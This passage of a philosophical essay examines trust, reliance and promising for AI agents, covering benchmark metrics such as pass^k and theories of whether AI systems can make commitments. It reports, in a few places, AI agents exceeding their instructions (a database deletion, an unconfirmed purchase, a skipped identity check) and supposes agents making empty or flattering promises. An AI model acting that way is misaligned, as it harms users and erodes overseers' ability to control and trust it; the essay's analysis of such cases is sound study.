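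Kelsall (2024) draws a more radical conclusion from similar cases. Sarah needs a cat sitter and thinks Tom and Anna equally good, but she asks Tom because he lives on her street. Surely she trusts Anna just as much, even though she doesn't rely on her. In another case, a regulator must apply the same rules to three organizations. It believes two of them would behave well without supervision, but it has to supervise all three closely because of the third. Kelsall says the regulator trusts the first two, although it can't rely on them in the way that trust would justify. He defines trusting people as believing that *if* you relied on them to keep a commitment, they would keep it. He then associates betrayal with what he calls "trusting reliance", in which you actually rely on them to keep a commitment.

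Hawley could answer that Sarah thinks Anna is *trustworthy*, which is different from trusting her to look after the cat this week. Anna hasn't agreed to look after it, so she wouldn't be betraying anyone if it went hungry. This reply preserves the link between trust and betrayal, but it makes Sarah's natural remark, "I do trust you, Anna", less accurate than it sounds.

Evaluation does not depend much on which side is right. A company that requires human approval for every action by its AI agents could still hold, as Kelsall's regulator does, that some agents would keep their commitments without it. Both sides agree that the evidence should concern commitments. Marta's 95 reports are poor evidence of whether her assistant keeps its commitments, because they are evidence about what it does when it has made none.

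### Reliance without trust

Other cases are meant to show that someone can rely on a commitment without trusting. Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, described Elizabeth, who has ordered food for an important work dinner. Shortly before the dinner, a friend texts her about the caterer's dire record. She now firmly believes the food will be late, but there's no time to do anything else, so she hopes for the best. She still believes the caterer has a commitment, and Tallant says she is still relying on it. He concludes that Hawley's account wrongly implies that she trusts the caterer.

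But Hawley adopted Richard Holton's notion of reliance, under which relying on someone is "incompatible with outright belief" that they will fail. If Elizabeth is sure that the food will be late, she isn't relying on the caterer in this sense, even though she has no alternative. Under the repaired definition, she therefore distrusts the caterer, which sounds right.

The reply works less well if Elizabeth only has serious doubts. Kelsall's example is Sam, whose wife Susan has had an affair and promised to be faithful. Sam stops himself from checking up on her because he wants the marriage to recover. He relies on her promise without believing either that she will keep it or that she won't. Under Hawley's definition, this is trust. Kelsall objects that trust would then return the moment Sam stopped checking, when his doubts were greatest. People who have been through this, he says, describe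 trust as coming back slowly. He cites studies in which partners treated the urge to monitor phones and passwords as a sign that their trust had not recovered. The objection looks sound, and Hawley's definition probably needs some positive expectation that the other person will keep the commitment.

Tallant goes further and proposes replacing commitment with what ought to happen. On his account, you trust people to do something if you believe they ought to do it and would do it if you called on them. The account covers both people and ladders because "ought" can be moral, as when someone ought to keep a promise, or predictive, as when a sturdy ladder ought to take your weight.

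Tallant's remaining cases against Hawley are less convincing. In one, Ash, who is very unlikely to win a race, sincerely tells an interviewer that he is there to win, and a desperate gambler bets everything on him. Tallant says that the gambler believes in Ash's commitment and relies on him, yet doesn't trust him to win. But Ash has expressed determination, which is a state of mind, and commitments in Hawley's sense are not states of mind. Ash may owe his sponsors his best effort, but he doesn't owe anyone a victory.

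In another of Tallant's cases, a blackmailer forces a man called Smith to agree to rob a shop, and a detective plans an operation around the robbery. She can say that she was "trusting" Smith to rob the shop, though she would hardly feel betrayed if he refused. Hawley could answer that coercion creates no genuine commitment, and that the detective is using "trust" the way people do when they talk about trusting a shelf. Even if Tallant's broader use of the word is better, the original distinction remains. Marta only expects her report to arrive, while Felix also thinks there is a moral obligation to deliver his.

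### Reliable or not, committed or not

Hawley's two questions lead to four cases once we also ask whether the person or system has a good record. The table shows which attitude fits each.

| | Has a commitment | Has no commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Trust: a human assistant who promises a report by Friday and sends it | Reliance without trust: the colleague with too much lunch, or the shelf |
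| **Unreliable** | Distrust: the neighbour who always promises to turn off her music | Neither trust nor distrust, and good reason not to rely: the colleagues and the champagne |

A reliability score can separate the top row from the bottom one, but it can't separate the columns. Imagine an experimental transcription program that gets half the words wrong, and whose developers have advertised nothing and warned everyone. Nobody should rely on it. But distrust would be the wrong attitude, because neither the program nor anyone behind it has let anybody down. (For an AI system, the commitment may belong to the company and not to the software, and Hawley doubted that the difference between trust and reliance carries over to groups.)

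The rows also oversimplify, because a system can be reliable at its work and much less reliable at keeping its commitments. Suppose one assistant promises to finish 100 jobs on time and finishes 90. A second finishes only 50, but it promises just the 30 it can tell are straightforward, warns that it may not manage the rest, and keeps all 30 promises. The first leaves ten commitments unfulfilled and the second leaves none, so the second is more trustworthy by Hawley's standard, although it would score far lower on a reliability benchmark.

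Most people would still, rightly, give most of their work to the first assistant, but they couldn't tell from its promises which ten jobs need a backup. The second assistant does every job it promises to do, and 20 of the 70 it doesn't promise. Someone with a single important deadline might prefer the second.

Whether the first assistant merits distrust depends on why the ten jobs failed. An unforeseeable outage would excuse it, but promising the jobs without checking that it had the data would not. D'Cruz discusses a similar case in which your nephew, a newly qualified lawyer, begs to represent you in a difficult trial. D'Cruz thinks you could have grounds to distrust him even if you don't doubt his commitment, if he is ignoring a professional duty to know the limits of his expertise.

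Such distrust tends to spread from one task to others. If an electrician offers to rewire your house and you suspect he doesn't know the limits of his skill, you will hesitate to let him work on the plumbing. Similarly, a user who catches an assistant promising reports without checking the data has some reason to doubt its promises about calendars and invoices, even if it has handled both well so far.

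If an evaluator counted only broken commitments, an assistant that answered every request with "I'll try" would have a perfect record, and a developer who trained a system on that score alone might well produce such an assistant. Hawley's idea of meta-commitments suggests also checking whether the assistant makes the commitments its role requires. The role of a delivery-scheduling assistant, for example, includes naming delivery times, so the evaluator should record how many reasonable requests the assistant committed to and what share of those commitments it kept.

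## What reliability benchmarks measure

Tests of AI agents rarely consider what an agent has committed to do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Developers have usually run each task once and reported the agent's accuracy, the share of tasks it completed successfully. A single run doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again, so since 2024 more researchers have run each task several times. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard that ranks agents mainly by accuracy, has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability.

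### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most common measure of repeated success. It gives an agent a customer service job at a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent told the customer everything they needed to know.

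Programmers already used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code, because a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. But an airline can't try several ways of cancelling a customer's flight and then choose the best one. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") as the chance that all k attempts succeed.

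If an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 0.43. The chance of at least one success in eight runs is almost exactly 1. Felix's assistant sends 95 reports in 100, so on the same assumption it has about a 7% chance of going 52 weeks without missing one.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. For nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, this is 9/45, or 0.2. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 has a true pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so an estimate of 0.2 is too low for it. But the same agent will sometimes succeed in all ten runs and get an estimate of 1, and the average estimate over many repetitions of the experiment is 0.43.

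A benchmark's pass^k is an average over its tasks, so it also depends on how an agent's failures are spread among them. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed a single run 69% of the time and all eight runs 44% of the time. If its chance of passing had been 69% on every task, the second figure would have been about 5%. It must therefore have passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 44% on one run, but over eight runs Sol scored 18% and Astra 13%.

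A benchmark can count the tasks a model gets right on every run or those it gets right at least once. Which count matters more depends on whether the user can check the results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding in unfamiliar software, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for nine. But Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and Astra did so on 36. Someone who can run five attempts and recognize a good one should prefer Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

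### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argued that repeated success is only part of reliability. They surveyed safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the testers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
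| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Whether the outcome, the mix of actions, the order of actions and the use of resources stayed the same |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats, and reworded instructions | How much accuracy the agent kept under each of the three changes |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
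| Safety | Had a language model check transcripts for breaches of set rules | Compliance and the severity of harm |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and outcome consistency is the mean of these scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in five of ten runs scores 0. One that succeeds in nine of ten scores 0.64, and so does one that succeeds in only one of ten, because consistent failure counts the same as consistent success. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

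An agent that fails steadily therefore counts as consistent. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online results page, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. That agent is unreliable in the ordinary sense of the word. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate consistency from ability because an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task. If Felix's assistant failed only when one office sent its figures late, he could check for that on Thursday. But he would have to read its consistency score alongside its accuracy.

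The testers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, though a retry could still succeed. Most models coped well with faults and with changes such as new date formats. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble for at least some models.

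Predictability scores use the confidence, from 0 to 100, that an agent reports after finishing a task. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the agent's success rate. An agent that says 90 every time but succeeds on 60% of tasks is off by 0.3, so it scores 0.7. If it said 60 every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures, and the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's, but on τ-bench most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures.

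Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaches none of the testers' constraints. On τ-bench, for example, the agent must verify customers' identities, charge and refund the right amounts, and make no unauthorized changes. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so there was no harm, but this is still a breach, and inspecting the final database would not reveal it. Yao and colleagues had already acknowledged that an agent could pass their test despite violating the shop's policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation.

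Of the twelve metrics, compliance comes closest to commitment-keeping, because breaking a constraint counts against a system even if the outcome is good. Recent models break fewer constraints than older ones, although incorrect charges and refunds remain common.

### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 that contained errors. They also used 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions may require searching the web, reading files or running code. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average can obscure rare but severe failures.

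One study found that AI agents' accuracy had risen steadily over two years while their reliability had improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Across the 15 agents tracked, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Some of this contrast comes from how the score is built. Robustness makes up a third of the total, and 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 on it, so it has little room to rise. A gain of 0.1 in the reliability score is also not directly comparable to a gain of ten points in accuracy. The consistency results are more convincing on their own, since they show that agents often fail at tasks they have already completed.

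*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, gave reasons why they might be wrong to worry. If reliability kept rising linearly, it would reach 100% in three years, though they expected each further tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They also accepted that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if they were rare enough, which they thought would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work.

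The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Other benchmarks have run newer models repeatedly on the same tasks, but they mostly measure repeated success and not the other dimensions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of each task in simulated business software. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs but second when every run had to succeed. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time.

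The gap is similar in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, where success rates fell by about 31 points when models had to succeed on all five attempts instead of at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks completed at least once were completed on every repeat. The main counter-evidence comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of dependent software requests. The leading models' five-out-of-five scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their averages, so on these tasks they could repeat their successes nearly every time. One small model lost 26 points.

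Models can be unreliable even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026 to test whether models answer simple questions correctly on every attempt. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for just over 92% of the groups of easy questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%.

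### What the scores leave out

The tester decides what counts as success in all of these benchmarks. Customers have some influence over the compliance score, since cancelling a booking is not a breach if the customer asked for it. But an agent can't add to its obligations by saying it will do something. Suppose an agent handling a return tells the customer, "I'll also check whether your other order qualifies for a refund", and then never looks. If the database ends up correct and the agent has breached none of the listed constraints, it gets full marks, even though a human assistant who did the same would have broken a small promise.

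The scores also don't depend on whether the agent owes the result to anyone in particular, so Felix's Monday message wouldn't change his assistant's accuracy, outcome consistency or pass^k.

These three measures also don't depend on whether the agent assured the user that it would succeed or warned that it might fail. Predictability is a partial exception, because confident failures lower the score. But the testers ask the agent for its confidence only after the task is over, and the user never sees the answer. An agent could assure Felix on Monday that the report was certain to arrive, fail to send it, and then give its confidence as 10 out of 100. It would get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.99 for that task, even though Felix had gone into his meeting expecting figures he never received.

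### The case for measuring only reliability

Evaluators may not need to measure anything beyond reliability. If an assistant tells Felix "you will have it" about a report, he mainly wants the report, and a tester can check whether it arrived without settling what the assistant meant. Testers can also give two systems the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the results. Promises are harder to compare because one assistant may make a hundred and another only thirty.

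Reliability also has a long history in safety engineering. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and they can assess an autopilot against that target without asking whether it has any commitment to flying safely. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They define failure broadly, to include unauthorized actions and breaches of privacy, and they count it as a success if a system recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and asks a human to review the case.

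This approach doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Pan and colleagues say that an agent "should not be treated as a moral subject". They say developers should specify its work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, and restrict its authority as they would an untrusted account's. These restrictions work whether or not the agent's assurances are sincere.

Many of the failures that worry people are also reliability failures. Rabanser and colleagues discuss an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that their metrics could have exposed both weaknesses before release. That is easier to claim in hindsight, but both cases involve requirements that a tester could have written down. A tester could also require that a system do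 what it told the user it would do, and on one view this makes commitment-keeping a kind of reliability.

The case is strongest where someone can specify the requirements in advance, as an airline can with its refund rules. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this is often difficult for AI agents, which may face instructions and tools that their designers did not specify. Sometimes the agent's own words determine what the user needs. If Felix had asked only for a weekly report and the assistant had set the Friday deadline in its message, a tester who worked from his request alone would not know that a report sent on Saturday was late.

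## Whether an AI system can make a commitment

A tester can use Monday's message to decide when Felix's report is due without assuming that the message bound the assistant to anything. A parrot that has learned to say "I'll pay you back tomorrow" owes nobody any money. Sceptics think AI systems are in much the same position, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To make a promise, a speaker must be able to do the promised act, intend to be bound, understand the obligation, persist until it falls due, and be answerable if the act doesn't happen.
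2. AI systems lack at least one of these features.
3. So when an AI system writes "I will", it makes a promise in form only.

The argument is valid, and the sceptic needs to show only that AI systems lack one feature that promising requires. Someone who disagrees has to show, for each proposed feature, either that promising doesn't require it or that an AI system could have it.

### What a promise requires

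J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who began the modern study of speech acts, separated what people do simply by speaking from what they do only if their words have some effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives requesting and announcing as examples of the first kind, and persuading and alarming as examples of the second. Austin put promising in the first kind. On his view, you can make a promise to someone who doesn't believe you, even though you have failed to persuade them.

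A promise requires more than the right words, since an actor who makes one on stage owes nothing afterwards. In the 1960s the American philosopher John Searle listed what else has to be true. The speaker and hearer must be communicating normally, not joking or acting. The speaker must be talking about a future act of her own. The hearer must want her to do it, and she must believe that he does, or the remark would be more like a threat. It must not be obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway. She must intend to do it, and she must intend her words to put her under an obligation and the hearer to recognize this from what they mean.

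Searle held that only a sincere promise requires the intention to do the promised act. A man who borrows money and never means to repay it has still promised to repay it, so Searle said that an insincere promiser takes responsibility for having the intention. A critic therefore can't show that Felix's assistant made no promise merely by showing that on Monday it had no plan to send a report. The critic has to show that the assistant didn't intend its words to count as binding it, an intention that even the dishonest borrower has.

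The condition that a promised act must not be something the speaker would obviously do anyway seems too strict. Kant would have passed his neighbour's window anyway, but agreeing to do so still gave her a claim on him. The condition probably determines when a promise is worth making, not when it binds. Otherwise, an assistant that always compiled its reports on schedule could never promise to do so.

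### Why promises bind, and what follows for machines

Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions are essential, partly because they disagree about why anyone has to keep a promise.

On practice-based theories, people can make promises only because they share a practice of promising, just as a batter can hit a home run only because baseball has rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Rawls's version, in which the central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances is to do X, unless some excuse applies. If the practice is just, people who use it for their own benefit and then break the rule free-ride on everyone else.

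An assistant can apparently make a promise under the rules of promising, since it produces the right words in the right circumstances. It is much less clear whether it has interests of its own that the practice helps it further. R. M. Hare objected that the rules of a game can't give anyone an obligation to play it. If he is right, an assistant's message might count as a promise under the rules and still leave the assistant with no moral obligation, which is roughly what sceptics mean by a promise in form only.

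T. M. Scanlon doubted that promising needs a shared practice. He imagined two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river. Each one's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side, and they manage to agree to throw the weapons back. Scanlon based the obligation on expectations rather than on a shared practice. On his account, you must do something if you deliberately led someone to expect it, you knew they wanted to be assured of it, you meant to assure them, and you both knew all this. You are excused only if they release you or you have some special justification.

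This theory is demanding because the speaker has to know what the hearer wants and knows. It also has a peculiar consequence for unreliable promisers. Scanlon considered a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If obligation depends on expectation, he seems to have no obligation to keep it. By the same reasoning, Felix's assistant could escape its obligations by getting worse at sending reports.

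Critics also object that expectation theories are circular. The hearer expects the act because the speaker promised it, but the promise binds only because the hearer expects the act. After a few months, Felix can avoid this circularity by basing his expectation on the assistant's record. But then the assistant's obligation to him would depend on its reliability, and it would have no obligation to him in the first week.

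On authority-based theories, a promise gives the hearer a right over what the speaker does, as in David Owens's example of the lift home. Joseph Raz thought that people have the power to bind themselves because it is valuable to them, letting them shape their lives and cooperate with others. He allowed that institutions could have such powers too, for somewhat different reasons, so one could argue that an assistant should have the power because it would be useful to Felix. But speakers can only give away authority they have, and an assistant may have none over its own conduct if an operator can rewrite its instructions at any moment.

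### Being able to do it, and lasting until Friday

Whether an assistant can do what it promises depends on its setup. An assistant that promises to send a sales report can do so if it has access to the sales figures and an email account, but not otherwise. Being unable to do something doesn't always prevent someone from promising it, though. When someone like Hawley's person who can't say no misses a deadline, we don't conclude that they never promised to meet it.

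Persistence is more puzzling. The model generates Monday's message and stops. Unless the surrounding program starts it again, nothing running on Tuesday takes Friday into account. On Friday, the program may run another copy of the model, or a newer model, and give it notes on what the earlier one wrote.

Human promisers don't have to keep a promise constantly in mind. They sleep and think about other things, and a firm can replace its whole staff between taking an order and delivering it. But whoever owes the promise must still exist when it falls due, and something must prompt them to act. A stored note and a timer can prompt an AI system. It is harder to say who owes the promise, because that depends on whether the model, the agent or the company made it. Persistence is therefore a serious problem for a chatbot that keeps no record and can't act after its reply, but not for AI systems in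 general.

### Intending to be bound

Many sceptics would say that language models don't intend anything. Green and Michel (2022) argued in *What Might Machines Mean?* that artificial speakers can still perform speech acts under certain conditions. As Tiehen explains in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, Green and Michel proposed requiring only that a speaker have an objective, rather than an intention, because some kinds of intention arguably need consciousness. Engineers already talk about the objectives of their systems.

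This makes the requirement easier to meet, but the objective would still need the right content. A system whose only objective was to produce replies that users rate highly might write that it will send a report by Friday because users like hearing that. It would not have the objective of being bound to send the report by Friday, or even of sending it.

*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2020) questioned whether human promisers need to intend to create an obligation. Someone who borrows her brother's baseball glove and promises to look after it may only intend to put his mind at ease. She foresees that she will have an obligation, but creating one isn't her purpose. Liberman thought that even someone who doesn't believe in obligations could make a sincere promise.

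On her own theory, a promise expresses a resolution to do something. Resolving to do something commits a person to doing it, other things being equal. Publicly expressing a resolution creates the same commitment, even if the speaker has no such resolution. This explains why the dishonest borrower has to repay the money.

Under Liberman's theory, it wouldn't matter whether Felix's assistant had resolved to send anything on Monday. But Liberman was writing about people, who can resolve to do things and sometimes only pretend they have. A sceptic can answer that something that can't resolve to do anything can't express a resolution either, and that its sentences only resemble those of people who can. So the theory gives good grounds for dropping the requirement that a speaker intend to be bound, but it doesn't show that everything that produces the words of a promise has made one.

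### Understanding the obligation

Tiehen argues that language models can't perform speech acts at all, whatever one thinks about their intentions. The argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that statistical patterns alone can't establish what causes what. For example, in the Spanish region of Murcia, church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think the more likely explanation is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain, but the correlation by itself would also fit the prayers having worked.

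Tiehen argues that language models can't understand causes because they learn only correlations between pieces of text. They therefore can't understand minds, which requires grasping how beliefs and desires cause people to act. A speaker who asserts or promises something intends the hearer to recognize her intention, and she can't do that without some idea of what an intention is. On this view, a church chatbot that writes "Please God, make it rain" at suitable moments isn't praying, and Tiehen calls it a "prayer parrot". If the same analysis holds for all speech acts, the chatbot can't promise either.

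Tiehen acknowledges that the argument may fail if speech acts require only that speakers express a state of mind or follow a convention. A practice-based theorist could therefore accept everything Tiehen says about minds and still hold that the assistant has made a promise under the rules.

Tests of how well models reason about minds may also count against the argument. In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions involving six nested states of mind (what I know that you believe that I want, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen accepts that such results would "demolish" the argument if taken at face value. The reply is that the models might succeed by learning how words like "believe" occur together, without understanding beliefs.

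That worry was reasonable for written tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is much less convincing for current agents. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results. An agent repairing software may change one line, rerun the program, and check whether the fault is gone. This is the kind of intervention that Pearl thought necessary for finding causes, so the premise that these systems can learn only from passive records now looks false.

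Even so, predicting that Felix will be annoyed on Friday is different from recognizing that he has a claim to the report. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* gives the example of a friend who asks you to keep a secret, then tells you he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Someone who understands promises knows that telling the police would break the friend's trust and that it is still the right thing to do. Understanding an obligation involves knowing when it should be overridden. Language models can discuss such cases fluently, but further testing is needed to find out whether what they say about promises affects how they treat their own.

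### Answering for a broken promise

The premise about being answerable is the most difficult to reject. Ryan was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had said that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organizations behind it. Ryan agreed that an AI system can be competent, and that people can have confidence in it and be vulnerable to what it does. He thought this was enough only for a "rational" account of trust, which treats trust as a prediction and so describes mere reliance. If trust depends on goodwill, the system would have to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it, but Ryan thought nothing matters to an AI system. If trust depends on what the trusted party ought to do, that party must be "an appropriate subject of blame", and he thought an AI system was not.

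Herman Tavani tells a story about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, yet he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him, because its software left it unable to do anything else.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, made a similar argument about doctors. In his example, Brendan has a chronic illness, and Dr Smith has looked after him for 15 years. When his pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will help. His trust gives her an obligation, provided that he has made it known to her and the task is within her competence. If an AI system misdiagnosed Brendan and he died, people would look for fault in its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and would think it misguided to blame the software.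 Hatherley concluded that an AI system can't bear the obligation that Dr Smith has.

Hatherley worries that AI systems may become so accurate that doctors have to defer to them. Brendan might then get better diagnoses but lose a relationship in which someone owed him her care.

Other sceptics draw similar conclusions from what conversation involves. *AI assertion*, by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, holds that assertion is a social practice with rules, so only something that other speakers can sanction can make assertions. Promising presumably requires at least as much. Felix can leave a bad rating or cancel his subscription, and the company will notice, but it is doubtful whether either would be a sanction against the assistant, because that seems to require the assistant to have something to lose.

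In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models can't be cooperative speakers because people don't owe them the respect that cooperative speakers deserve. Such speakers care about getting things right for one another, and Almotahari counts this care as a kind of respect that deserves respect in return. The argument is valid, but anyone who is unsure whether AI systems can take on obligations may be just as unsure whether people owe them respect.

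Another reason for Ryan's conclusion was that calling AI systems trustworthy would make it easier for manufacturers to shift blame onto them. If a self-driving car crashed because of a faulty decision, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to "shrug its metaphorical shoulders" and point to the car's autonomy. This is a good reason to be careful about what we call AI systems, but it doesn't show that a system could never be responsible. When an employee makes a careless mistake, we can blame both the employee and the firm.

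Sceptics also have to account for the many conversations in which people act on a chatbot's words. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, starts from the idea that speech acts always create commitments and entitlements between particular people. He argues that treating a chatbot as someone else's representative can't account for all of these commitments and entitlements, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

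Ryan and Hatherley seem to be right about most present systems. We have no established way of blaming an AI system that amounts to more than correcting or replacing it. But they infer that this is true of all AI systems, and it might depend on what a system can do.

### A test for having a commitment

Michael and Salice (2014), in *(How) Can robots make commitments?*, treated the question as a design problem. They discussed robots that would engage in commitments, be motivated to honour them, and expect others to be motivated in the same way. If Felix promised to upload one office's figures by Thursday and forgot, an ordinary program would report a missing file, whereas an assistant that expected him to be motivated to keep his promise would have planned around it and would remind him of it.

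A robot like that would be useful whether or not it owed anybody anything. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) makes the stronger claim that the right pattern of behaviour is sufficient for having a normative commitment. He takes such a commitment to be more than a tendency to follow a norm, so a system that only conforms to a norm may not be committed to it. A committed system may also sometimes fail, just as people can be committed to fighting climate change and know that they are doing too little, if they accept criticism and are prepared to do better.

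He doesn't think researchers can find such commitments by looking inside a model, because existing methods for detecting beliefs there are too unreliable. Some fail when a sentence is negated. He proposes testing for what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. The tester chooses a goal, changes something that makes it easier or harder to reach, and checks whether the system switches to the best strategy still available. For example, a student who usually takes an hour over a test has adapted if she does equally well in 45 minutes. Changing only the colour of the paper wouldn't test her ability to adapt, because it makes the test no easier or harder.

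Commitments vary in strength. One vegan eats meat when she is hungry and there is nothing else on the menu, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein says that one commitment is stronger than another if the conditions that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. This means that everything that defeats the stronger commitment also defeats the weaker one, and the weaker one has further conditions that defeat it. Some commitments can't be ranked this way. If one person gives in only to hunger and another only to politeness, neither set of conditions contains the other.

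He thinks language models already have some weak commitments. If a user told GPT-3 that three plus three was seven, it might apologize and agree, whereas GPT-4 kept answering six. But he also describes image generators that were asked for a room without an elephant, drew one anyway, apologized for the mistake, and drew another. These systems are old, but they show the difference between apologizing for an error and being able to correct it.

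This approach also partly answers the sceptics about blame. Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by the limitation that caused them. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence because she isn't competent to drive. The distinction depends mainly on whether the person could reasonably overcome the limitation.

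AI systems have limitations that people lack, so we would have to decide anew how to treat them. A person who promised Felix something in writing would seldom forget it just because he phoned the next day, but an AI assistant might lose track of the promise when he switched from text to voice. If the assistant could learn to check its notes, the lapse would be a mistake to fix. If it kept forgetting every week despite Felix's complaints, Fleig-Goldstein would say that it lacked the competence that blame requires. He doesn't claim that some weak commitment makes a system a responsible agent.

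Critics may object that Fleig-Goldstein's definition is too broad and describes persistence rather than commitment. He accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it could work unplugged, fetch bread from the bread box, and order more when the box was empty. He even allows that a stream might have a very weak commitment of this kind, because it finds new routes downhill around obstacles.

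Promises raise a more specific problem, because a system can have a goal without owing anything to anyone. Suppose Marta's assistant finds another source whenever its usual data is missing, and works around every other obstacle too. It would have a normative commitment to sending the report, in Fleig-Goldstein's sense, although it has promised her nothing. Felix's assistant is supposed to owe the report to *him*, and he can cancel the obligation by saying he no longer needs it. To test for this kind of obligation, an evaluator would have to choose a different goal, such as keeping a promise unless the person it was made to releases the assistant from it.

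The test is also weak on motives. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system that recycles only to deceive people is still committed to recycling, as a step towards its larger aim. By that standard, even the merchant Trifonov was committed to repaying the officer for as long as the arrangement was profitable.

### Would a wider concept of trust help?

Philosophers may have defined trust too narrowly. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) suggests treating the question of how to define it partly as a choice about which concept would serve us best. He wants the concept to distinguish trust from reliance, have explanatory strength, fit people's emotional responses, and make sense of distrust. He thinks that if everyone shared one concept and understood how they were using it, it wouldn't matter whether it covered machines. But people use the word in different ways, and he finds the usual arguments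 against a wider use inconclusive.

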